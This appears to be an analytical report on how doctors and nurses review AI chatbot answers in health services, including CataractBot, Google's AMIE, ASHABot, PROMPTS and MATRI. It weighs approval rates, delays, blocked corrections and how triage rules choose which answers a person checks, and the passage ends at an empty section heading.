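Reviewers rated 84.5% of medical answers and 69.5% of logistical answers as accurate and complete. These rates are calculated from counts in Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues' journal paper on the deployment, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*.

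| What the bot sent and what the reviewer did | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer: reviewer tapped "Yes" | 1,033 | 266 |
| Gave an answer: reviewer tapped "No" | 112 | 62 |
| Gave an answer: no verdict | 5 | 78 |
| "I don't know": reviewer tapped "Yes" | 32 | 16 |
| "I don't know": reviewer tapped "No" | 83 | 62 |
| "I don't know": no verdict | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 1,268 | 529 |

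The published rates leave out answers that nobody judged and count an approved "I don't know" as a success. These choices matter little for medical questions, since 81% of them got an actual answer that a doctor approved. For logistical questions, the figure is only 50%, so a hospital that advertised a 69.5% success rate would overstate how often the bot gives an approved answer to them.

Doctors marked 32 of the 118 "I don't know" replies to medical questions as accurate and complete. Some of these verdicts may have been sensible, since the reply suggests booking a consultation, which is the right advice for some questions. But "Yes" takes one tap, while "No" requires the doctor to write something, so a busy doctor has a reason to tap "Yes" even on a reply that gives the patient nothing. The counts don't distinguish between these two cases. Adding a fourth button for "correct not to answer"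 would make that possible.

Sachdeva and colleagues count about 25% of logistical questions and 1% of medical ones as ignored. In 18 of these cases, a reviewer marked the answer as wrong but never corrected it, despite reminders. The bot had told those patients that the answer was wrong and to wait for a better one.

Of the ignored logistical questions, 78% came on the day before surgery, when people wanted to know what time to arrive. CataractBot's designers had not given it access to the hospital's schedule, in order to protect patients' privacy. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's phone number. Coordinators had little reason to keep answering such questions, since the answers could not go into the knowledge base and the next patient would ask again. Sachdeva and colleagues now suggest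 letting the bot look up the schedule, with patients controlling what it can see.

The design also failed when a reviewer needed to ask the patient something. About 9% of corrections contained a question, such as a request for the patient's hospital number. When the patient replied with the number, the reply went to the bot, which treated it as a new question and answered "I don't know".

The average wait of 160 minutes for a verified answer must leave out any answers that nobody verified. Questions go to the second reviewer only after three hours, and 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones did. More than half of the questions therefore waited longer than the average, so many of the others must have had a verdict quite quickly to keep the average that low.

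Sachdeva and colleagues found hallucinations in five answers, or 0.3%. When one patient wrote just "Reports?", the bot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team, which it had no way of knowing. One researcher coded the answers, counting one as a hallucination only if it contained information missing from the passages the bot had retrieved. An answer copied faithfully from a mistaken entry would therefore not count. The bot gave such an answer during the pilot, after the senior surgeon approved a correction that had an extra digit in the hospital's phone number. Three people received the wrong number before anyone fixed it.

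The deployment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better informed, or staff busier, than they would have been with the telephone alone. The researchers worked for Microsoft or Sankara and declared this a potential conflict of interest. In the pilot, the surgeon who decided what entered the knowledge base also co-wrote the paper.

### Whether the bot learned from its corrections

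Reviewers approved 65.6% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by about 8 percentage points. Over the same period, the senior surgeon accepted 205 of the 290 corrections she judged. She often expanded them, and the text she added was on average 84% longer than the operating doctor's correction.

New entries probably explain part of the rise, since they filled gaps that had led to "I don't know" replies. But the people who wrote the corrections also judged the later answers. If a bot repeats a surgeon's own advice to her, she is likely to approve it whether or not another surgeon would. Reviewers may also have become more lenient as the novelty wore off. A doctor in the pilot said the answers had improved and added, "I am mostly just saying yes", which could reflect better answers or a greater readiness to approve them.

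A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether changes to the knowledge base improved the bot's answers. It could put the first month's questions to the bot again with the final knowledge base, mix the new answers with the old ones, and ask ophthalmologists from outside the hospital to score them without knowing which were which.

Because the bot learned from several surgeons, their disagreements also entered the knowledge base, including the two intervals for washing one's hair, ten days and two weeks. When an attendant asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor advised waiting a month, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks before adding it. Another doctor told a patient to avoid oily food after surgery, although the bot had answered from the knowledge base that the patient should continue the usual diet. Sachdeva and colleagues found that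 most factual corrections reflected doctors' preferences like these.

The instruction for GPT-4 to prefer newer entries resolves conflicts between a correction and the original documents, but it does not help when two corrections disagree. The bot answers from the three passages closest to the question, so rewording the question slightly can bring up a different surgeon's rule.

Jain's slides on the project, *DILBot*, list contradictory entries as a continuing problem. The suggested remedies include dating each correction and having an LLM rewrite the old passage. Dates work well when a rule has changed, but when surgeons have different preferences, every patient would get the advice of whichever surgeon made the latest correction. Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, with standard answers in which surgeons fill in their own numbers. This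 should be feasible because the bot already has the name of each patient's surgeon. It would stop surgeons from correcting one another's rules, though patients who compared their instructions could still find differences.

### Results from the other branches

CataractBot now also runs at Sankara's hospitals in Hyderabad and Jaipur. In slides, Jain reports more than 7,500 questions from over 1,800 patients and attendants at the three sites, and "Yes" verdicts on more than 90% of answers. Ho and Jain give later totals of more than 10,000 questions and 3,000 patients, with over 20 doctors checking the answers.

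Jain reports that reviewers at three hospitals approve nine answers in ten, but he doesn't say how he calculated the figure. If it is right, the bot's approval rate has held up well outside Bangalore. However, the 2024 deployment's rate for medical questions would also have been about 90% without the "I don't know" replies, so the new figure may reflect better answers or a different calculation. Neither source gives separate results for each hospital, or new figures for delay and ignored questions.

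When a new question resembles one a doctor has already dealt with, the bot now shows the patient the earlier verified answer and asks whether it settles her question. According to Jain's slides, the software first removes personal details and checks that the old answer applies generally. It then picks the 20 most similar past questions, ranks them and checks whether the answer fits.

Reusing a doctor's earlier answers should reduce both the delay and the workload, because a common question would need a doctor only once. But it departs from the rule in Microsoft's instructions for BYOeB that an expert must verify every response. Even if a patient can tell that the old question matches hers, she cannot tell whether the old answer suits her eye, because she might have diabetes or a different surgeon. Ramjee and colleagues had warned that a service should reuse answers only for similar patients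 who ask in similar words.

### When the patient acts before the correction arrives

During the 24 weeks, doctors judged 1,145 medical drafts that gave an actual answer and marked 112 of them, about one in ten, as wrong or incomplete. Patients had those 112 answers for nearly three hours on average before learning that a doctor had found a problem.

Most of these answers were probably not dangerous. Doctors mainly added missing information, and only 7.8% of their corrections to medical answers fixed factual errors, which would be about 15 answers in six months. But a missing precaution can matter as much as a false statement. The studies did not track what patients did before doctors corrected the answers, so they cannot show that the delay was harmless.

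Before surgery, people in the pilot asked whether they could eat and whether to take blood thinners on the day of the operation. They often needed an answer by the next morning. Doctors checked answers most often at lunchtime and in the late afternoon, so the answer to a question sent at ten in the evening could easily go unchecked until after breakfast.

Ramjee and colleagues suggest sending only verified answers, with no instant draft, for high-risk uses such as cancer treatment. This would prevent patients from acting on an unchecked draft, but those who wait too long may look elsewhere. In the pilot, some patients checked the bot's draft against Google when verification of an urgent question took too long. Ramjee and colleagues call for a study comparing the two arrangements directly.

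A hospital could, however, let the bot answer questions about washing hair at once and hold its drafts about medicines or fasting for review. The patient would then get a message with a number to call if she needs an answer sooner. The three-hour escalation is too slow for the held questions. A deadline based on the time of the operation would make more sense, and the bot already has the date.

### When WhatsApp blocks the correction

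A late correction may also fail to arrive. WhatsApp lets a hospital send free-form messages only within 24 hours of the patient's last message. After that, it delivers only templates, which are standard messages that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has approved in advance.

*Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this rule on a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. The study analysed 98,607 messages that the bot had sent to 3,696 mothers. None of the 35,500 free-form messages sent within the 24 hours failed, but 98.6% of those sent later did. The change at the 24-hour mark was abrupt. Among messages sent between 18 and 30 hours after the mother last wrote, all 114 sent before the mark got through, and 72 of the 79 sent later failed.

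One of the blocked messages offered the mother a chance to speak to a medical professional. The bot sent it one second after a weekly pregnancy guide. The guide arrived because it was a template, but it did not reopen the 24-hour window, so the free-form offer that followed usually failed. The offer reached 0.3% of mothers whose window had closed. The service's scheduler did not check for this, and Adepoju and colleagues call such failures silent because the system logs a message as sent even though it never arrives.

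The study concerned scheduled messages and did not look at corrections, but WhatsApp's 24-hour limit applies to both. CataractBot's verified answers took an average of 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 135, so few can have arrived more than 24 hours after the question. The corrections most likely to miss the limit are those to messages that reviewers neglected. If a coordinator cleared a backlog after a long weekend, WhatsApp would reject her free-form corrections to anyone who had not written again, and she might think that the patients had received them.

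Staff face the same problem with errors they discover later. By the time someone noticed the extra digit in the phone number, it could have been too late to send a free-form message to the three people who had received it.

Adepoju and colleagues estimate that sending the Nigerian offer as a template would have reached 81 to 87 in 100 mothers whose time had run out, compared with 17 if the bot had waited up to a week for them to write. They assume that Meta would approve the template and that it would arrive as reliably as the service's existing ones. At the rate they used, each template costs about one US cent.

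A hospital should have such a template approved before it launches the service. The template could say that a doctor has changed an earlier answer and give a number to call. If it only asked the patient to reply, many might never see the correction, since only about 12% of the Nigerian mothers wrote anything within a day of the offer. The bot had not given them a reply button, however, so a direct request might get more replies. Before sending a correction, the software should check how long ago the patient last wrote, and it should alert a staff member if delivery fails. If the correction concerns a medicine or a symptom, the staff member should then phone the patient.

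## Letting the AI take the history and a physician approve the advice

A service needs late corrections only if patients get advice before anyone has checked it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that talks to patients immediately but gives them no advice until a physician has approved it. The system, called guardrailed AMIE, is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research chatbot for medical consultations. It interviews the patient, then drafts a note for the physician and a message for the patient.

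### From the interview to the approved message

In one of the paper's examples, an actor plays Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain who has vomited twice in the past week. AMIE first takes a general history, including her diet, medicines and family's illnesses. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow them down. Finally, it summarises what Amy has said and asks whether it has missed anything.

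Amy replied that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. AMIE had not asked about this. Its summary also left out that she took ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, for headaches.

A second AI agent checks each of AMIE's replies before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, trying up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues define this advice as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a particular test or medicine. When Amy asked whether she might have cancer, AMIE told her that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case and email her instructions.

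People sometimes disagree about what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The model behind the second agent matched about 96% of the final labels, but the researchers based those labels on the two students who agreed with each other most.

A third agent writes the note in a standard format called SOAP, which covers what the patient reported (subjective), any measurements (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It then uses the note to draft a message in plain language. Amy's message recommended an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera.

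The physician works on a review screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, and check the transcript for anything the note omits, such as the ibuprofen. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Because AMIE gives no advice during the interview, no physician has to be present. Amy can describe her symptoms at midnight, and the physician can read the case between appointments the next day. But telling Amy to go straight to an emergency department would probably count as individual advice under the paper's definition. AMIE told her only that the coffee grounds could be "a sign of something significant". A real patient in her position might be bleeding while she waited for the email, and the trial did not test how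 long that wait would be.

### What the simulated trial found

Vedadi and colleagues chose the conditions for 60 cases, and a laboratory that prepares simulated clinical examinations wrote the cases for patient actors. Under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to handle the conditions in only half of the cases independently. Actors performed each case once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were 20 early-career physicians, with a median of 4.5 years' experience, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. AMIE and the clinicians worked by text under the same rule against giving advice, and the clinicians wrote their own notes and patient messages.

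Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Then 19 independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
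| Messages the reviewer approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Cases where raters judged the combined quality favourable | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases where raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Reviewers approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, but the raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 30 cases. In 26 cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. They rated the combined quality of the notes, edits and decision favourably in 41 of AMIE's cases and as poor or worse in 12.

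AMIE did better than both comparison groups on combined quality, but this doesn't show that it is a better clinician. Physicians are used to telling patients what they think, usually in person. In this trial they had to type, withhold their opinion and write up the case for a stranger, without training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues warn against judging the clinicians' ordinary work by these results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed all of the paper's authors.

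### Why the edits did not improve the diagnoses

Reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of AMIE's 60 cases, left its quality unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Reviewers improved the diagnosis more often when a person had done the interview, in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and ten of the other group's.

One reason may be that AMIE's lists of diagnoses had less room for improvement, so changes were more likely to make them worse. An automatic scorer marked AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

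Reviewers also edited for other reasons. They often shortened AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians', for example by removing the explanation of why one diagnosis was likelier than another. Some told the researchers that they had been writing for other clinicians or for billing as well as for the patient. A rater judging only the medical reasoning might mark down a cut that a busy colleague would welcome. The raters may also have disagreed with the reviewers about the medicine, as the eye surgeons in Bangalore did about washing hair.

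The result does not show that AMIE's messages could safely go out unreviewed. Reviewers held back four of them and asked for a follow-up. Their edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up but made AMIE's choice of tests worse. Reviewers also removed invented details and sometimes advised more urgent care. One such change could matter more to a patient than several small changes to a list of diagnoses, but the diagnostic score does not measure its benefit or the errors that reviewers missed.

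The trial gives a hospital reason to doubt that a physician will improve a good AI diagnosis when she reviews only the same transcript. The reviewers had no medical records and could not examine or question the patients. In interviews afterwards, they asked for more options than sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, ordering tests or calling an ambulance. They might have made different decisions with those options.

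### Where the 40% saving comes from

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% of the time physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The widely quoted 40% time saving therefore compares physicians in two different studies. Within the trial, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because the notes were longer.

The comparison is also with consultations conducted entirely by typing, which few physicians normally do. A clinic that sees patients in person or by video would need to time its own appointments before assuming it would save time.

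The 40% saving also excludes the follow-up consultations that reviewers requested. If each of the four patients whose message was held back then needed a full text consultation, the average physician time per case would rise from 60% to about 67% of a consultation, and the saving would fall from 40% to about 33%.

Even so, a time saving is more plausible here than for portal messages or for the AI-drafted reports in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*. AMIE's reviewers also had to check everything, but they did not have to interview the patient, which physicians do themselves in an ordinary consultation.

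The work left to the physician may be tiring. Seven of the reviewers, who completed an adapted NASA Task Load Index and gave interviews, described editing as mentally demanding. A physician who spends an afternoon reviewing still makes the decisions but no longer does the easier parts of a consultation, such as asking routine questions.

### Watching the chats live in a Boston clinic

In AMIE's first test with real patients, by contrast, a physician watched every chat as it happened. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on the test, which ran from April to November 2025 in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

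Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version used the newer Gemini 2.5 models. Unlike guardrailed AMIE, it ended the chat by listing possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

A physician supervisor joined by video call, helped the patient share her screen, then switched off the camera and watched. Supervisors were to stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

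Of the 114 patients who began the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

The supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. On either count, some patients needed a supervisor's help even though no chat was stopped.

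These patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem. Still, two patients who began a chat had an excluded concern, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A service that screens patients by the reason for booking should expect some of these cases.

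Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 and somewhere on the list in 88 (90%). Independent physicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

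The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both her record and AMIE's transcript. Google has since extended AMIE to live video consultations, and *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes these in simulated settings. Video might let AMIE observe more of what a clinician can, but it would not give AMIE the patient's record.

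In the clinic study, the researchers saved AMIE's treatment plans for the ratings and showed them to neither patients nor clinicians, so nobody approved them. The study therefore tested how safely AMIE could interview patients and suggest diagnoses, but not how well a physician can review its advice.

The study also had no comparison group. Every patient chatted with AMIE, so the study cannot show whether the chats made appointments shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients safer. In October 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The March version of the paper bases its findings about relationships largely on interviews, in which clinicians said that they built rapport more quickly and that patients arrived better prepared. Clinicians and patients both knew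 they were in a study, and Alphabet funded this one too.

The clinicians' survey responses were more mixed. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, the clinician had not managed to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. Clinicians found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of the other 44 surveys and somewhat unhelpful in four. Some complained that it arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

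### How much physician time live and later oversight take

A live supervisor has to stay until the patient finishes typing. In Boston, supervisors also helped patients with passwords and screen sharing before the chat and talked to them afterwards. The supervisors said that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. A different clinician then saw the patient for the usual appointment, so the supervisor's time was all extra.

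If an AMIE interview lasts about as long as a physician's own text consultation, a physician who supervises it live spends at least as much time as she would have spent doing the consultation herself. A physician who reviews it afterward spends about 60% of the time a consultation would take. Brodeur and colleagues call live oversight "resource intensive", though they regard it as a gold standard for safety.

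According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner at the telehealth company Alan must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. The doctor then reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The doctor doesn't have to watch continuously but can't put off checking the replies until the next morning, so the service can run only when enough doctors are on duty.

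Live supervision may still be worthwhile for a new service. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of chats would need stopping, a hospital would have to watch about 300 in a row without a stop. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours of physician time, not counting any help with screen sharing. The hospital could then move to later review, provided the patients and the software stayed much the same. The software changed in Boston, where the researchers switched to a faster Gemini model after 50 chats to reduce delays.

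If a physician reviews the interview later, nobody is on hand for an emergency. Two of the three remarks by Boston's supervisors concerned emergencies, and a reviewer reading the transcripts the next morning might have made them too late. Before the interview, a hospital could show every patient general instructions on when to call an ambulance, which would not count as individual advice. The software could also alert a nurse on duty when a patient mentions a warning sign such as vomiting blood, but only if the sign comes up in the interview. AMIE covered about 64% of the listed warning signs in the simulated trial, and its interview with Amy included the coffee grounds only because she mentioned them unprompted at the end.

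## Choosing which answers a person checks, and who checks them

AMIE's reviewers read every case, and CataractBot sends its doctors every medical answer to check. A helpline that gets thousands of questions a day can rarely have a person check every answer, so it lets software answer some questions alone and passes the rest to a person. The risk to patients then depends heavily on how the helpline chooses which questions to pass on.

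### Six rules and the errors they miss

Veronica Kavindu, of Makueni County, Kenya, was in the last trimester of her second pregnancy when she developed headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. She texted PROMPTS, a free helpline for pregnant women and new mothers. The reply advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding, according to *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, published by IDRC, a Canadian research funder that supports the service. Someone from PROMPTS also phoned her to ask how she was. IDRC presents this as a success, but headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, and its account doesn't mention a blood pressure check.

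IDRC does not say whether software or a person wrote the reply. If software did, the service's rule for selective review would determine whether anyone else read it.

| Rule | What a reviewer reads | Errors that reach the patient unread |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Messages that the software rates as urgent | Dangers that the patient describes in mild or vague words, and wrong answers to routine questions |
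| Topic | Answers on chosen subjects, such as medicines | Dangerous questions that the software files under a harmless subject |
| No answer found | Questions to which the model replies "I don't know" | Confident wrong answers |
| Uncertainty score | Answers for which the model's confidence falls below a set level | Wrong answers with a high confidence score |
| Second model's verdict | Answers that another model marks as wrong | Mistakes that the second model also overlooks |
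| Random audit | A share of all answers, picked by chance | Nearly all individual errors, though the service learns how common they are |

Most of these rules could miss a reply like Kavindu's. The model produced an answer, possibly with high confidence. A second model might approve it too, because the advice suits most women with swollen legs. An urgency rule would send her message to a nurse only if the software assessed the headaches and the swelling together.

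### Asking a person only when the bot has no answer

ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, not from patients. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASHABot* how the system works and how 35 people used it in Rajasthan. ASHAs are volunteers with three or four weeks of initial training who each serve about 1,000 people. Their supervisors are nurse-midwives with 18 months of training.

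The bot uses the same BYOeB software as CataractBot, but its designers changed the review because the nurse-midwives were already overstretched. GPT-4 answers from a knowledge base of government handbooks and other documents, and no nurse-midwife checks the answer. If GPT-4 finds no answer, the software notifies the health worker and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have sent relevant replies, GPT-4 picks the most common answer and sends it to the health worker. If there are too few replies or the vote is tied, the software sends the question to more nurse-midwives. A doctor must approve an answer before it enters the knowledge base.

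Before the launch, staff of Khushi Baby, the non-profit that ran the service, asked the bot 374 test questions. They marked 273 answers as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The bot answered "I don't know" to the other 75. Under ASHABot's rule, nurse-midwives would have received those 75 questions but none of the 9 that the bot answered incorrectly. Three of the 9 errors came from government-approved documents that contradicted each other, for example on doses.

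Two doctors also scored samples of the answers. Average accuracy was 94% for the 63 answers the first doctor read and 85% for the 100 the second read. These averages do not show how many answers were wrong. However, the published spreads are consistent with a three-point scale on which the first doctor gave 6 answers the lowest mark, while the second gave 5 the lowest mark and 35 the middle one.

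Some questions need a person even when the bot can answer them. One health worker told the researchers that she had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded session. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She said that she would otherwise have kept visiting the children's homes to make sure they were well. Even if the advice was right, a supervisor would presumably want to know about a vaccination mistake, but the rule did not pass the question on because the bot had an answer.

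### What happened to the questions ASHABot passed on

Over 107 days in 2024, 20 health workers sent ASHABot 1,612 medical questions, and it had no answer to 264 of them (16.4%). The software sent 15 nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 26 per unanswered question, and they agreed to look at about a fifth of the requests. Each question received 2.28 replies on average, fewer than the three required, so only 19 of the 264 got a majority answer. Those 19 answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

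The designers required three replies to guard against one person's mistake. This left 245 questions without an answer from the bot, although nurse-midwives had replied to many of them. A service with few reviewers could instead pass a question to a doctor if three replies do not arrive by a deadline.

Most of the nurse-midwives said they ignored questions because they saw no incentive, financial or otherwise, to take on another online task. Some resented questions that they thought experienced health workers should not need to ask. Others were afraid of leaving a record of what they did not know, and one said, "They will judge me." Most therefore stayed silent instead of replying that they did not know, so the software could not distinguish between a question that was too hard and a nurse-midwife who was busy.

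They also worried about being held responsible for advice they had given without enough information. One declined to say how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because a doctor might have prescribed bed rest if the pregnancy was high-risk. Others received dosage questions without being told whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the bot gave them no way to ask. A minority felt less exposed to blame because the bot combined several people's answers.

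The nurse-midwives also wanted to learn whether their answers were right, but the bot thanked them whatever they wrote. Ramjee and colleagues found that most of them learned something by looking up the harder questions. Showing them the final answer might therefore give them a reason to take part, with little added effort.

### How PROMPTS sorts messages in Kenya

PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, works on basic phones. It answers common questions automatically and passes higher-risk ones to trained nurses. The service began with about 100 questions a day and was receiving about 12,000 by February 2025, when IDRC counted 3 million registered mothers. Jacaranda Health's more recent description of the service, *PROMPTS*, gives a figure of more than 15,000 a day.

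The sorting software has changed at least twice. From 2018, Jacaranda translated messages into English with Google Translate and sorted them with a model from Google's Vertex AI platform. In June 2022 it introduced a classifier that reads the mixture of Swahili and English that mothers write. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe this classifier in *TRIM-AI*. The current system uses Gemma, a family of LLMs from Google.

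TRIM-AI ranks messages by urgency but does not write answers. It estimates how likely a message is to belong to each of 58 categories, such as headache, bleeding or family planning. Experts have given each category a risk score, and a message's urgency is the average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities. For example, a message with a 70% chance of being about backache (risk 2) and a 30% chance of being about bleeding (risk 10) would have an urgency of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. A message that is certainly about a complaint with a risk of 5 would go ahead of it in the queue, although the woman who sent the first message may be bleeding. A service could avoid this by also flagging any message with more than a small chance of a grave danger.

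If the software assigns a message to a category with more than 75% confidence, it sends a reply that clinicians have already approved. For "headache", all pregnant women get one text and all women who have given birth get another. The software then asks the woman whether the reply answered her question, and closes the case if she says yes. If she says no, writes something else or does not respond, a helpdesk agent follows up.

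The mother therefore helps decide which answers a person checks although, like CataractBot's patients, she cannot judge whether a reused answer is medically right for her. Jaundice in a baby, which Zhang and colleagues class as highly critical, was among the categories that got automatic replies in their test. If a mother reads a reassuring text and answers "Yes", she removes her baby's case from the helpdesk's list.

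On test messages that helpdesk agents had labelled, TRIM-AI chose the right category 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the older system. When it labelled a message "bleeding", it was also right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the older system. Neither figure measures the share of bleeding messages that TRIM-AI recognised, which matters more for safety.

The improvement hardly showed in live use. For two weeks, Jacaranda randomly assigned 7,311 messages to TRIM-AI or the older system. On the topics the researchers analysed, 79.5% of the mothers who answered the follow-up question said yes with TRIM-AI and 78.9% with the older system. A senior official said that automatic replies built on TRIM-AI had cut the helpdesk's workload by about 12%, but Zhang and colleagues give no measurements to support this figure.

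### What the randomised trial of PROMPTS tested

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, half of which invited pregnant women to join PROMPTS. The trial recruited 6,139 women in November and December 2021 and finished interviewing them in August 2022. TRIM-AI arrived only in June 2022, so most of the women's questions must have gone through the older classifier. The trial did not test the current Gemma-based service.

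Women from the facilities that offered PROMPTS did 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations better on five of six combined measures, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. These differences are small but may still be worth having, since Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* puts the cost at 74 US cents per woman enrolled. The researchers found no significant effect on seeking care after a danger sign (95% interval, −0.01 to 0.08).

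That last result concerns the outcome that sorting by urgency should affect most, but it is weak evidence about the sorting itself because the trial compared a whole package with ordinary care. The package also included appointment reminders and 10 to 40 informational messages a month during pregnancy. The women reported all outcomes themselves. Vatsa and colleagues say that software handled about 86% of helpdesk cases automatically and that agents responded to high-priority cases within a minute. They did not measure how many of the automatic replies were wrong or how many dangers the software missed.

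### Reusing answers that clinicians have approved

The main risk with an approved reply, as with CataractBot's reused answers, is that the software sends it to the wrong person. MomConnect, the South African health department's service for mothers, has a question service called Ask-A-Question. It uses LLMs to match each message to a list of frequent questions and sends urgent cases to a helpdesk. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports 83% accuracy for the matching, so about one match in six may be wrong.

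By 2025 the service had handled more than 880,000 questions, and about 100,000 urgent ones had needed a person. Reach, which helped to build it, also reports 85% accuracy in detecting urgency, but gives no definition. If about 11% of questions are urgent, software that never flagged anything would be right 89% of the time. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier what share of urgent messages its software misses and how many non-urgent ones it flags.

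MATRI, a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India, uses approved text for messages about dangers and lets an LLM write the routine answers. This division is sensible because most of GPT-4's dangerous drafts in the Boston cancer study got the urgency wrong. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on written Japanese cases and found that it repeatedly recommended too little urgency for warning signs, an error that fluent answers can hide.

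Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe two checks. Before the LLM writes anything, software searches a woman's message for phrases that indicate a crisis, such as heavy bleeding or thoughts of suicide. If it finds none, it compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. When the software finds a match, it sends her a text written by experts that tells her to seek care at once or the same day. The software checks again after the LLM has drafted an answer, and if the draft indicates a danger, replaces it with one of these texts.

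The test used 450 queries based on 150 invented patients, in English, Hindi and Assamese. Of the 270 queries from women who needed care, the software sent 239 to an expert text and missed 31 (11.5%). It missed 4 of the 135 emergencies and 27 of the 135 cases that needed care the same day. It also gave the less urgent same-day advice in another 14 emergencies.

The check on the draft produced 160 of the 263 warnings (a total that includes false alarms), and the check on the message alone produced 103. A service that sorts only the incoming messages could miss dangers that become apparent in the draft.

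The software used a prepared text for 17 of 781 real queries. Experts also reviewed all 17 and agreed with the decision in 15. They did not search the other 764 for missed dangers in the same way, so the real miss rate is unknown. That rate has mattered more since the launch in January 2026, because more questions about symptoms mean more missed dangers if the rate stays the same. In a randomised comparison with about 30,000 users, women with the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many messages as those with the platform's older question-answering system, and 1.58 times as many about specific symptoms.

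### How many dangers sorting misses

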